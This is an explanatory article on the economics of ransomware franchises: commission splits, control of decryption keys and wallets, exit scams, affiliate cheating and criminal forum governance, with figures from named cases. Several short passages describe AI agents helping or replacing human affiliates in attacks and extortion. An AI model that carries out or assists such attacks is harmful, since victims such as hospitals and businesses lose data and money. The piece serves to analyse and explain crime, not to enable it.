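# Ransomware franchises and AI agents: what changes if the affiliates are software

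## What is a ransomware franchise, and what would it mean for an affiliate to be software?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until somebody pays for the key. In most of the large groups behind it, a core team called the operator writes the malware, runs the website where victims bargain and pay, and manages the brand. Independent criminals, called affiliates, break into victims' systems, attack them with the operator's tools, and give up a share of each ransom. The security industry calls this ransomware-as-a-service, or RaaS. "Ransomware franchise" means the same thing but describes it better, since the operator lends out a name and a way of doing business along with the program.

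Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware victims paid $220 million in 2019, $1.1 billion in 2023 and about $820 million in 2025. Those estimates rest on private data. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) used public Bitcoin records and found nearly $700 million in likely ransom payments that nobody had reported before.

Affiliates do most of the work in a ransomware franchise. AI agents can now do some of this work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Whether agents would replace affiliates depends on what affiliates do and who would run the software.

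### One attack, from access to cash

In 2023 three Americans with jobs in cybersecurity became affiliates of BlackCat (also ALPHV), an operator whose malware was used to target more than 1,000 victims worldwide. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the men promised BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom in return for the use of its malware and extortion platform. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, which works out at roughly $240,000 for the operator and $320,000 for each man.

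The department does not say how the men got into that victim's network. Affiliates often break in themselves, but they can also buy entry from an access broker, a criminal who sells access to compromised networks. Aleksei Volkov of St Petersburg found weaknesses in company networks, sold the access to several groups, and took a share when a victim paid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. Other brokers charge a flat price. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes brokers who collect stolen logins in bulk, check which ones give access to real businesses, and resell the best for thousands of dollars each.

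One supplier of access can serve many franchises. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the man behind Qakbot, a network of infected computers, gave access to those computers to attackers who used eight brands of ransomware, in exchange for a cut of the proceeds.

Once inside the network, the affiliate extends its control, copies whatever looks valuable and starts the encryption. At this stage, the operator mostly provides the tools. A web portal lets the affiliate generate a copy of the malware with its own encryption keys, and many portals include a chat channel to the victim.

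Accounts differ on who then negotiates the ransom. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti group, reports that affiliates typically do, and Cable and colleagues agree. Secureworks researchers wrote in a 2021 history of ransomware, hosted by Sophos, that operators usually do. Practice probably varies from group to group, and some groups use a specialist. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated for the Karakurt group, never broke into a network himself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global ransomware group negotiator involved in $56 million cyberattacks sentenced*, he studied the stolen data, negotiated or advised on negotiations, and received 10% of the ransoms he negotiated. Victims often hire companies to negotiate with the attackers, buy the cryptocurrency and make the payment.

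Laundering is the last step. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) describes attackers routing Bitcoin through various services to hide who owns it before they cash out. Zolotarjovs's cut passed through several wallets and was converted to roubles. The BlackCat affiliates laundered their own shares. Other attackers use mixing services, which break a payment into many small transfers, or exchanges that knowingly help criminals.

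One person may do several of these jobs or sell just one as a service. The NCSC and NCA warn that investigators therefore often cannot attribute an attack to a single culprit.

### Double extortion and the leak site

A victim with good backups can restore its files and ignore the ransom demand, so attackers began copying the data before locking it. In double extortion, they demand money both to unlock the data and to keep the stolen copies private. If a victim doesn't pay, the group names it and publishes its files on a leak site. The BlackCat affiliates published patient data from one victim, a doctor's office.

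Secureworks researchers first saw the tactic in April 2019, in attacks with ransomware called Snatch. The Maze group made it notorious. In November 2019 Maze published data from the company Allied Universal, and Sophos counts this as one of the first times a group publicly carried out its threat. By June 2021 Secureworks was tracking 27 operations that named and shamed their victims.

Leak sites are also the most convenient public record of who has attacked whom, but they are a poor record because victims who pay promptly may never appear on them. When the operator Avaddon shut down in 2021, it released decryption keys for 2,934 victims, but it had publicly named only a small fraction of them.

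A franchise's promise not to publish stolen data is worth less than it seems, because victims cannot check it. When the National Crime Agency disrupted LockBit, then one of the largest franchises, in 2024, it found that the group had kept data even from victims who had paid, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

### How franchises took over

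Until the mid-2010s, the person who wrote a piece of ransomware usually also spread it. These campaigns infected huge numbers of individual machines and demanded a fixed, fairly low ransom for each. CryptoLocker, the best known of them, collected about $3 million over nine months in 2013 and 2014.

From 2015, some crews began breaking into an organisation's network, moving around it by hand and locking as much as they could in one go. Each attack took far more effort, so a crew could carry out fewer, but it could demand a much larger ransom. By 2020 Maze was reportedly demanding an average of $4.8 million per victim.

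Recruiting outsiders let operators grow without doing all that work themselves. Oosthoek and colleagues date the first reports of ransomware-as-a-service to 2016, and suggest that Locky, which dominated that year, may have been the first example. Bursztein, Invernizzi and McRoberts (2017), in *Unmasking the ransomware kingpins*, give more credit to Cerber, which overtook Locky in 2017 by offering a cut to anyone who could infect users. Cerber signed up hundreds of affiliates, but only a few of them caused most of the infections, so any discussion of replacing affiliates with software should account for the differences between them.

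*Different ways to cook a crab* (Mundo Alguacil and Fokker, 2019) traced hundreds of malware samples to individual affiliates and found that GandCrab was the biggest franchise of 2018 and early 2019. The franchise model was widespread from 2019. In the payments that Oosthoek and colleagues collected, 16 franchise groups took in $95.7 million, while 71 older-style groups took in $5.5 million. The data came partly from volunteers and over-represent some groups, but the gap is too wide for that to account for it.

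RUSI argues that ransomware grew because criminals organised themselves better, by specialising, building brands and focusing on victims that could afford to pay. The technology was mostly old. Groups ran short of labour before they ran short of targets. When the Cl0p group stole data from over a thousand organisations at once through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, it seems to have struggled to deal with them all.

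### How far the comparison with a legal franchise goes

A fast-food chain gives its franchisees a name that customers recognise, equipment and procedures that work, and rules to follow, and takes a percentage of sales. A ransomware operator does nearly all of this with its affiliates. The brand matters because a victim is more likely to pay a group with a record of handing over working decryption keys. Phipps and Nurse (2026), in *Inside ransomware groups*, reviewed 551 sources on Conti, LockBit and BlackCat and found that all three worked on their brands and screened recruits. BlackCat dropped affiliates who earned too little and gave its best earners a "Plus" status with extra features. Many operators also forbid certain targets, such as hospitals, though they enforce these rules unevenly and often only after the affiliate has broken in.

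The franchise comparison fails wherever it depends on law. An affiliate who thinks the operator has withheld money cannot sue, as a franchisee could, and may know the operator only by a username. Cable and colleagues note that affiliates may move freely between groups, whereas a restaurant owner has a lease and a contract. Operators can disappear just as easily. GandCrab's administrators announced a "well-deserved retirement" in May 2019, and within weeks KrebsOnSecurity (2019) was reporting growing evidence that they had regrouped behind a more exclusive programme, REvil, though the people behind REvil said they had bought GandCrab's code. By 2026, according to the security company Group-IB, prominent programmes had disappeared with their affiliates' money, and experienced crews saw dependence on any franchise as a liability.

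### Two kinds of agent

Economists would call the operator's difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do a job, but the two want somewhat different things and the principal cannot watch the work. For example, someone selling a house wants the best price, while an estate agent on a small commission may prefer a quick sale. Economists call conduct that the principal cannot observe "hidden action" and the trouble it causes "moral hazard".

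In a ransomware franchise, the operator is the principal and the affiliate is the agent. The operator may have to rely on its affiliates to learn whom they have attacked. The NCSC and NCA report that LockBit at first denied responsibility for the attack on Royal Mail, the British postal service, until it worked out which of its affiliates had done it. The affiliate in turn relies on the operator for working decryption keys and, where the operator collects the ransom, for its share of the payment.

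The BlackCat case contains another example, on the victims' side. Angelo Martino, one of the three affiliates, worked as a negotiator for ransomware victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes how he sold the confidential negotiating positions of his employer's clients to BlackCat attackers, who used them to push up the ransoms of five victims. The clients could not see what Martino was doing, but they had legal recourse, unlike an operator or affiliate cheated by a partner. In July 2026 a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, and investigators seized $10 million of his assets.

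In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on someone else's behalf, so an affiliate is an agent even if he has never used a language model. An AI agent is a piece of software. The two ideas can overlap, because software may also do things its user neither wanted nor noticed. But they are easy to confuse, so it is safest to call the human partner an "affiliate" and the program an "agent".

### Three ways to replace an affiliate

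"Replacing affiliates with AI" could describe at least three arrangements, which differ in who runs the agents. All of them need a language model, either from a commercial supplier, which can cut a user off, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision.

An agent-equipped affiliate is a human affiliate who stays in the franchise and hands much of the work to AI agents. The agents replace some of the affiliate's own labour and perhaps that of helpers the affiliate would otherwise have paid. The bargain with the operator does not change, and the operator still has to deal with a pseudonymous partner who may cheat or leave. The operator may also provide the AI. Black Kite, a security company, reports that a group calling itself TITAN AI Team advertises automated analysis of stolen data to its affiliates, though Black Kite is sceptical of the figures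 in the sales pitch.

Operator-run agents would remove the affiliate. The core team would run the attacks with its own software, keep the whole ransom and take on the risk of the break-in. In British law, as the NCSC and NCA point out, writing and selling ransomware is one offence and carrying out an attack is another, so an operator that did both could face both charges. Conti came close to this model with human attackers. It ran mostly in-house, supplying most of the access and tools, paying most of its attackers a salary plus commission, and keeping the bulk of the profits. The wage bill proved a weakness in early 2022, when Conti's leader appeared to leave with most of the money and the group, unable to pay its staff, temporarily disbanded. Agents would not need wages, but the operator would still have to pay for computing power and access to models.

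An independent agent user attacks with AI agents and belongs to no franchise. This person directs the work an affiliate would do, without an operator. ZeroFox, another security company, argues that a shortage of expertise has long limited the number of ransomware attacks, and that an operation called JADEPUFFER shows an AI agent can supply the missing expertise. RUSI is more cautious about the same case because a human still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage.

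Getting malware would be the easy part of going independent. Someone once listed the source code of the Dharma ransomware for as little as $2,000, and the code for Conti and LockBit 3.0 has leaked. But according to the NCSC and NCA, the smaller crews that already use bought or leaked code are less likely to win large ransoms from big companies, and often lack the connections that the more profitable models depend on. An AI agent might make up for their lack of skill, but it would not give them a reputation that victims have reason to trust.

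## How do operators and affiliates divide the money and the work?

An affiliate in a large ransomware franchise usually keeps 70% to 80% of each ransom, and the operator takes the rest. One operator, The Gentlemen, now offers 90%, according to *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026). The deal also covers who holds the decryption keys, whose wallet the victim pays into, what it costs to join, and how much of the work the operator does.

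### The going rate in 2026

Two programmes, Qilin and The Gentlemen, lead the market. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) gives figures from the security company Check Point for July to September, when Qilin claimed 366 victims and The Gentlemen claimed 339. Palmer cites a Nord Security count that puts The Gentlemen ahead, by 383 to 363.

Qilin lets affiliates keep 80% of a ransom of up to $3 million and 85% of a larger one. *The Evolution of Qilin RaaS* (Thomas) traces these terms to a March 2023 Group-IB report, and Blackpoint Cyber (2026) still lists them. If the higher rate applies to the whole payment, Qilin earns $600,000 from a $3 million ransom but only $525,000 from a $3.5 million one. Presumably it accepts this to keep the few affiliates who can obtain ransoms that large. In the payments Cable and colleagues traced, the affiliate's average share also rose with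 the size of the ransom.

The founder of The Gentlemen, an experienced Qilin affiliate known as Hastalamuerte, left Qilin after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*. He then apparently used the 90% rate to recruit his former colleagues.

Several people may have to share that 90%. *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (Check Point Research, 2026), a study of the group's leaked chats, reports that affiliates often attack a victim together and split the money. The administrator, who is very likely Hastalamuerte, rents out the software, but he also distributes the payouts, chooses targets and assigns them to teams of two or three. He seems to carry out attacks himself too, since his contact ID appeared in 4 of the 29 cases that Check Point Research could examine. According to the research group PRODAFT, cited by Krebs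 on Security (2026), he also supplies affiliates with access to victims' networks, which they would otherwise have to gain themselves or buy from a broker.

The Gentlemen's operator takes a 10% cut, half the usual, and does more of the work. He may be accepting less to gain market share. He may also make up the difference on attacks he joins, where he can claim part of the affiliates' 90% as well.

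Sources differ on who negotiates with The Gentlemen's victims. Check Point Research reported that negotiations run through each affiliate's own messaging account, but KELA (2026), another security company, lists negotiation among the administrator's jobs. Perhaps affiliates handle their own cases and the administrator joins in on the large ones.

The difference in pay between the two leading programmes is modest. Davison puts the median ransom payment in the third quarter at $400,000, of which an affiliate would keep $320,000 at Qilin and $360,000 at The Gentlemen. An affiliate who doubts that the operator will pay at all has good reason to ignore the extra $40,000. In the leaked chats, The Gentlemen's administrator judges rival programmes partly by whether they pay. He says DragonForce pays, and names it as one of only two he would choose.

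### Keys and wallets

The operator normally controls the decryption keys. The security company Forescout examined a database that hackers leaked in May 2025 and found that LockBit's control panel stored encryption keys for each copy of the malware that affiliates generated. Police had more than 2,500 decryption keys after taking control of LockBit's systems in 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. An affiliate who has collected a ransom therefore still needs the operator's help to get the victim a working decryption tool.

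This hold is weaker when an affiliate steals data without encrypting anything, because the operator has no key to withhold. Palmer reports that Qilin and The Gentlemen have adopted this method. In such attacks, the operator can bargain only with its leak site, other services and reputation.

The affiliate's leverage over the operator depends on who gets the money first. In most programmes the victim pays into a wallet that the operator controls, and the operator passes on the affiliate's share, according to KELA's *Qilin Ransomware Gang Adopts Uncommon Payment System* (2023). The affiliate has to trust the operator not to keep everything, as some operators have done in exit scams. In July 2023 Qilin announced that victims would instead pay the affiliate, who would then forward the operator's cut, as LockBit affiliates already did.

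*Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced ransom payments through the Bitcoin addresses in the leaked database and chats. The victim paid into an address that the attacker had given in the negotiation chat, so the affiliate could receive the money before LockBit did. In 16 of 19 cases, a single transaction then moved between 19% and 20% of the money to an address belonging to LockBit's administrators. This share fits LockBit's advertised commission. The transfer often followed the payment almost at once, while the rest of the ransom sometimes stayed where it was for days.

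Affiliates who collect first still face some risk. Thomas reports that Hastalamuerte explained the money he lost at Qilin by saying that the negotiation had "mysteriously disappeared" from his chat.

### Joining, and the rules

LockBit's rules required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin, worth about $100,000 in mid-2025, as an advance on future commissions. A deposit of that size deters time-wasters and undercover researchers, and the operator can keep it if the affiliate cheats. LockBit also offered a cheaper entry tier for $777, but few people paid for it. Castaño and colleagues counted 2,338 Bitcoin addresses set up to receive joining fees, and only 12 had ever received money. Forescout found that some affiliates had paid no deposit, possibly because the administrators already trusted them.

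The Gentlemen require an applicant to hand over at least one gigabyte of data stolen from a victim before the administrator gives him access to the control panel, according to The Hacker News (2026). This is meant to keep out police and researchers posing as affiliates. The test is clever because police cannot easily get the kind of data that a working criminal already has.

Operators do not fully trust every affiliate they admit. LockBit's administrators labelled 62 of the 75 accounts in the leaked panel "newbie" and only five "verified". The Gentlemen reserve some of their tools for verified partners.

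Almost every programme forbids attacks on Russia and its neighbours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Qilin Offers Legal Counsel to Affiliates* reports that Qilin bars attacks on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Anubis, which began advertising in February 2025, also excludes the BRICS countries (a bloc that includes Brazil, India and China), schools, governments and non-profit organisations. Its list does not mention hospitals. Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* suggests that hospitals' sensitive data and legal obligations may make them attractive targets for Anubis.

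LockBit enforced its rule on Russia much more seriously than its rule on hospitals. When affiliates attacked a Russian state-owned construction company and a Russian municipality in 2025, the victims got free decryption tools, which did not work, and LockBit suspended both accounts. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's leader apologised publicly, gave the hospital a free decryption tool and said the attacker was out of the programme. But the National Crime Agency later found that the affiliate had stayed until the police operation of February 2024, building 127 attacks, entering 50 negotiations and collecting several ransoms.

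Operators also compete on services. Qilin's panel lets affiliates write posts for the leak site, manage accounts for their own teams and contact technical support. In June 2025 Qilin's administrator announced a "call lawyer" feature, which promises an adviser to identify which privacy laws might apply to the stolen data. The aim is to persuade the victim that lawsuits and a damaged reputation would cost more than the ransom. Nobody seems to have confirmed that a real lawyer is involved.

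### Programmes that divide the work differently

Anubis offers affiliates three rates, depending on the job:

- 80% of the ransom for an ordinary attack with encryption
- 60% for an attack that only steals data
- 50% for somebody who has already compromised a victim and wants help with the extortion

In both of the lower-paid deals, affiliates get a detailed analysis of the stolen files to use against the victim. For data theft, this is an "investigative article" that Anubis threatens to publish. The group also says it will contact the victim's customers and report the breach to regulators. An affiliate who gives up 20 or 30 percentage points is partly paying Anubis to read the files and pressure the victim. Conventional programmes leave much of this work to the affiliate and offer a single rate, so its value can't be seen separately.

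DragonForce started as a conventional affiliate programme in 2023, but in March 2025 it declared itself a "cartel" and invited affiliates to create their own brands. It supplies the control panels, file storage, negotiation tools and leak site, and affiliates don't have to use its ransomware. Sophos expects this to appeal both to beginners and to skilled attackers who have their own malware but don't want to maintain servers. Because the affiliates share servers, a breach of one affiliate could expose the others and their victims.

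An affiliate who starts a new brand gives up the operator's reputation, which is one of the main reasons to join a franchise. DragonForce has still ranked among the ten most active groups in every quarter of 2026 so far. That ranking does not show how many of its affiliates use their own brands, or whether victims pay an unfamiliar name as readily as a familiar one.

Conti instead put many people on a payroll. *Money Over Morals* traced $21.9 million to Bitcoin addresses that staff had supplied for their salaries. One manager's budget was $146,294 a month for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. The largest team had 52 members, and 16 people worked on reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). Conti recruited partly through ordinary Russian job sites, and some employees did not know what the business was. They wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody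 would tell them their employer's name.

Wages suit work that a manager can check fairly easily, such as a programmer fixing a bug. It is much harder to judge how much effort an attacker has put into breaking into a network, which may be why Conti's salaried attackers also earned commission. Conti also worked with independent affiliates. Payments to 17 of 32 known addresses were immediately split between two wallets at an exact percentage. Conti's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%.

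Fixed rates are less common than the advertisements imply. Cable and colleagues found that LockBit's payments largely matched its stated terms. But at NetWalker, where reports had put the affiliate's share at 80% to 90%, the share actually paid ranged from 50% to 95%.

Aurora seems to have no standard rate. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, found one of Aurora's affiliates through a directory he had left open on the internet, which included his planning sessions with an AI coding assistant. Working with TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, CloudSEK followed two confirmed ransom payments and two probable ones. The splits were 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60. CloudSEK also heard through its contacts that Aurora negotiates the affiliate's cut for each victim, based on the size of the ransom and other factors such as revenue.

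CloudSEK does not say which side of each split went to the affiliate. If it was the larger side, as in most programmes, Aurora's affiliates kept between 54% and 79%, which is less than Qilin pays. But money from both sides of a split sometimes ended up later in the same group of wallets. Either the partners pooled their money before cashing out, or the first split was not a simple division between two parties. An access broker or a second affiliate taking a cut could also produce uneven numbers. Negotiated cuts are the most likely explanation given the information from CloudSEK's contacts, but the evidence covers only four payments.

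### How few affiliates earn anything

An affiliate with an 80% share earns nothing when victims don't pay. The best figures on nonpayment come from LockBit, because police seized its records in 2024 and hackers leaked its panel a year later.

WeLiveSecurity, a security blog, summarised a conference talk by the researcher Max Smeets as follows: LockBit had 194 affiliates, of whom 110 got an attack as far as negotiation and 80 received money. The National Crime Agency's own figures differ on one point. Of the 194 affiliates it identified up to February 2024:

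- 148 built at least one attack
- 119 negotiated with a victim
- 39 of those 119 appear never to have received a ransom
- 75 never negotiated, so they appear to have earned nothing either

The correct number for negotiations is therefore 119, and the 110 is probably an error. The other figure is correct, since 119 minus 39 leaves 80 apparently successful affiliates, or 41% of the total. The agency says the programme cost affiliates thousands, and up to 114 of them made no money despite also risking prosecution.

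Most individual attacks failed too. Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks with LockBit's services. At least 2,110 victims negotiated to some degree, so roughly 30% of attacks led to any negotiation.

The police figures show how many affiliates earned something but not how much. The leaked panel, which covers December 2024 to April 2025, gives a better idea of the amounts. LockBit had 73 affiliate accounts in that period, but Forescout found only 19 ransom payments. One affiliate, who called himself Swan, sent LockBit a commission of 4.22 bitcoin, or about $433,000, apparently on a ransom of around $2 million. That one victim produced about 85% of LockBit's commission, since the other 18 payments together brought in only 0.74 bitcoin, or about $76,000.

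At a 20% commission, those 18 smaller ransoms would have averaged about $21,000. One affiliate, Christopher, was responsible for nine of them. That leaves nine for everyone else, so at most 11 of the 73 affiliates can have earned any Bitcoin that Forescout could trace.

The true number may be higher. Forescout found two negotiations that seem to have moved off the platform, probably to avoid the commission, and it could not verify payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace. LockBit was also weaker by then and had filled with beginners. But the police figures come from its best years, when most affiliates still appear to have earned nothing.

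### Why the pay is a share

If an operator paid its affiliates a wage, as Conti paid its staff, it would also have to pay those who brought in no ransom. LockBit had 114 such affiliates, who would have cost it about $205,000 a month at Conti's average monthly wage of $1,800. Because they worked on commission, they cost LockBit almost nothing, and they had paid to join.

An operator could also charge a flat rent for its tools and let affiliates keep the whole ransom, which would give them the strongest possible reason to work hard. But few beginners could afford a rent that matched what the operator earns from successful affiliates. And once the operator had its money, it would have less reason to supply working decryption tools or look after the brand than if it took a share and earned more when victims paid.

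The share also has to be large enough to make the affiliate work hard when the operator cannot watch. Suppose, for example, that every ransom is $500,000 and an affiliate can put either a lot or a little effort into each attempt.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the victim pays | 20% | 10% |
| Average ransom per attempt | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost to the affiliate | $40,000 | $10,000 |

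High effort brings in an extra $50,000 per attempt on average and costs an extra $30,000, so the partners are better off together if the affiliate works hard. But the affiliate bears all of the extra cost and receives only part of the extra money. If *s* is the affiliate's share, high effort is worth his while only when

*s* × $50,000 ≥ $30,000, which means *s* ≥ 60%.

If the affiliate's share is 60%, he receives $60,000 per attempt on average and has $20,000 left after costs. The operator gets $40,000. If the affiliate's share is 50%, he would do better by cutting corners, and the operator's income would fall to $25,000 despite its larger share.

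An operator without competitors could instead offer a share of just 20% and accept low effort. The affiliate would break even, and the operator would keep 80% of $50,000, which is again $40,000.

Competition rules this out. Suppose that a rival programme offers the affiliate a deal worth $40,000 per attempt after costs. To keep him, the operator has to match that:

*s* × $100,000 − $40,000 ≥ $40,000, which means *s* ≥ 80%.

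The operator is left with $20,000 per attempt. It can no longer accept low effort from the affiliate, because it would then have to give him the entire ransom to match the rival's offer. In this example, the affiliate needs 60% to make the effort worthwhile, and the operator pays him another 20 points to keep him.

In the real market, affiliates differ in skill and neither side knows the odds in advance. But the example helps explain why affiliates can demand so much even though the operator owns the malware and the brand. It also shows how aggressive The Gentlemen's offer is. If a rival paid 90% on the same terms, an operator who matched it would keep only $10,000 per attempt. Affiliates also have many other programmes to choose from. Davison reports that 117 ransomware brands claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of them for the first time.

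## How do the partners cheat each other, and what keeps them in line?

The operator can keep the whole ransom instead of giving the affiliate its 80% share, and the affiliate can avoid the operator's 20% commission by settling with the victim in secret. Neither can go to court, so they rely on reputation, deposits, the rulings of forum administrators, and control over accounts and decryption keys. These safeguards work tolerably well in small disputes but badly when millions of dollars are at stake.

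### When the operator cheats the affiliate

On 1 March 2024, about $22 million arrived at a cryptocurrency address that researchers had linked to BlackCat. The money apparently came from Change Healthcare, an American company that ran systems pharmacies and hospitals needed to dispense drugs. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, later told Congress that he had decided to pay, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*.

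Two days after the payment, an affiliate calling himself Notchy complained on RAMP, a Russian-language forum for ransomware crews, that BlackCat had kept all the money, suspended his account and then stalled. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that BlackCat then shut down, blamed "the feds" and said it had found a buyer for its source code. Its website displayed an FBI seizure notice that several researchers recognised as a copy of one from a real raid the previous December. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft called this an exit scam, in which an operator shuts down and keeps what it owes its affiliates. SOCRadar's *ALPHV’s Roller Coaster, $22 Million Ransom* reports that RAMP's administrator, who had to judge Notchy's claim, reached the same conclusion.

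After the December raid, BlackCat had tried to keep its affiliates by raising their share to as much as 90%, which probably made an exit scam more tempting. If *s* is the affiliate's share and *R* is the ransom, an operator that cheats gains an extra *sR*. To earn the same amount honestly, it needs future ransoms worth *sR* / (1 − *s*).

| Affiliate's share | Extra gain from keeping all of a $22 million ransom | Future ransoms needed to earn that honestly |
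|---|---|---|
| 70% | $15.4 million | $51 million |
| 80% | $17.6 million | $88 million |
| 90% | $19.8 million | $198 million |

For comparison, Krebs on Security cites an estimate that LockBit extorted over $120 million from more than 2,000 victims. BlackCat could hardly expect to extort more with the FBI already in its systems. The rate Notchy was due is not public. The table also leaves out running costs and the chance to start again under another name, both of which make leaving more attractive. An offer of a 90% share may be a warning sign for an affiliate, unless the victim pays him first.

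DarkSide closed in a similar way in May 2021, a week after its malware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that DarkSide told affiliates it had lost its servers and that somebody had moved its money, and theirs, to an unknown address. Affiliates waiting for their share had no way to tell whether police had seized the money or DarkSide had stolen it. Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* raised the possibility of a scam, since DarkSide had just collected at least $9 million from two victims. But DarkSide's story may have been partly true, because the U.S. Department of Justice announced in June that it had recovered $2.3 million of the roughly $4.4 million that Colonial paid, according to Krebs on Security.

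Operators can also cheat and stay in business. In September 2021, a member of the forum Exploit published evidence that REvil's malware contained a hidden function for unlocking files without the affiliate. According to Flashpoint's *REvil's "Cryptobackdoor" Con*, affiliates alleged that REvil would pose as the victim to break off talks with the affiliate, then settle with the real victim in a second chat. One affiliate, known as Signature, had already claimed $7 million from REvil on these grounds. The hidden function made such a scheme possible, but it does not prove that REvil cheated Signature.

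Conti's affiliates suspected their bosses of understating ransom payments. One affiliate leaked internal material in August 2021 and complained that the bosses told the crew whatever they liked about what a victim had paid. Sophos' *REvil ransomware gang allegedly forced offline by law enforcement counterattacks* takes this to mean that Conti paid affiliates 70% of an invented, lower figure.

At LockBit and, since 2023, at Qilin, the ransom goes to the affiliate first, so the operator can't understate it. But the operator then has to trust the affiliate to pass on its cut.

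### When the affiliate cheats the operator

An affiliate can most simply avoid paying commission by moving the negotiation somewhere the operator can't see it, as two LockBit affiliates seem to have done in early 2025. The Gentlemen barely try to prevent this. In their recruitment post, quoted in Flare's *The Ransomware Franchise Wars* (2026), they say that the ransom note carries the affiliate's own contact details and that affiliates "fully control the negotiation process". This leaves less infrastructure for police to seize, but makes it harder for the operator to learn what the victim paid. The Gentlemen's 10% commission may give affiliates less reason to cheat, since hiding a $1 million ransom saves them $100,000, compared with $200,000 at a programme that charges 20%. But it also gives the operator more reason to cheat, because the affiliate's share is larger.

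An affiliate can also use the same stolen data to extort a victim twice. LevelBlue's *Behind the Scenes of the Change Healthcare Ransomware Attack Cyber Gang Dispute* reports that Notchy said he still had Change Healthcare's files, and that about a month later information from the company appeared on the leak site of another group, RansomHub, with a deadline of 20 April. The company faced a second demand over data it had already paid to protect. In an ordinary franchise, an affiliate who did this would keep the gain, while everyone who used the brand would share the damage to it. Notchy had even less reason to hold back because BlackCat's brand was already worthless.

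Some affiliates attack forbidden targets, and the operator may struggle to prove who was responsible. In January 2024, somebody breached AN Security, a private security company in St Petersburg, and suspicion fell on a LockBit affiliate. Flare's *Dark Web Drama* reports that LockBit's spokesman, LockBitSupp, accused Signature and said that rivals had framed the group. This may have been an excuse, but LockBit's code had leaked by then, so an outsider could have imitated one of its affiliates.

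After the Colonial attack, REvil tried to prevent similar trouble by requiring affiliates to get approval before infecting a victim. Such a rule gives the operator more control but also more work, and makes it harder for the operator to deny knowing what its affiliates were doing.

Affiliates also leave for rival groups. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* examined the list of 193 affiliate accounts that police found at LockBit. Twenty people had joined in December 2023, compared with an average of fewer than ten a month over the previous 18 months. BlackCat was offline that December because of the police raid, and LockBitSupp was openly inviting BlackCat's affiliates to join LockBit. The timing suggests that some accepted, although the list does not show where anyone came from.

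The most damaging thing an insider can do is publish what he knows. The Conti affiliate did it over money. The anonymous leaker of Black Basta's internal chats said he released them in early 2025 because the group had attacked Russian banks. Flare found a forum post about the leak in which someone also claimed that some of Black Basta's operators took ransoms and never supplied working decryption tools. The motive and the accusation are both hard to verify, but each involves a broken rule that the group had no trusted way to enforce.

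### How anonymous criminals govern themselves

It is odd that the business exists when the partners have so many ways to cheat each other. Traditional criminals can enforce a bargain with violence, but this is harder for online partners, who may know each other only by username and live thousands of miles apart.

In *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), the sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus tried to explain how an industry could develop under these conditions. Over seven years, he did fieldwork in 20 countries and interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals. He also used court documents, mostly American, and the archives of criminal forums. He avoided active offenders, partly because former ones had less reason to deceive him. He found many interviewees through earlier ones. The sample includes people a survey would never reach, but it is not representative.

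His explanation begins with repeated dealings. Ivan, a former malware trader, told him that an established partner would not disappear because he would "make more money by continuing doing business with you". That incentive only works among people who already know each other. Forums extended it to strangers by keeping a permanent record of sellers' posts and reviews, so a seller who cheats loses the value of a username with years of good reviews. The more exclusive forums also admit newcomers only if existing members vouch for them, and on some forums, a member who vouches for a cheat may have to compensate the victims.

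A forum also makes punishment easier. Administrators can ban a cheat, which destroys the reputation attached to his name. Angry partners sometimes go further and publish his real identity, knock his servers offline or make a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to his home.

Economists distinguish private governance, where people pay a third party to enforce their agreements, from self-governance, where a group spreads information about bad behaviour and punishes it together. Lusthaus finds that criminal forums mix the two. Members give evidence and shame cheats, but the administrators make the rules and can ignore their own rules. At Darkode, an invitation-only English-language forum, the administrators broke their entry rules to admit a leading cybercriminal known as J.P. Morgan, despite members' objections.

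Darkode ran from 2008 until police closed it in 2015, and a hacker later leaked its database. Lusthaus and the criminologist Benoît Dupont found 160 disputes in it that they could classify. The most common complaint, in 35 cases, was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. Losses ranged from $20 to $18,000, with a median of $300. Administrators took some part in almost 80% of the disputes, but the results look weak:

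- 12.5% ended with a ban
- 9.4% ended with an order to compensate the complainant
- 1.2% ended with a suspension
- 76.9% had no outcome that fitted these categories

Some disputes in the last group led to milder penalties, such as a locked sales thread, and others may have been settled privately. Darkode also had no formal escrow service, in which a neutral person holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, though a few members offered to do this informally.

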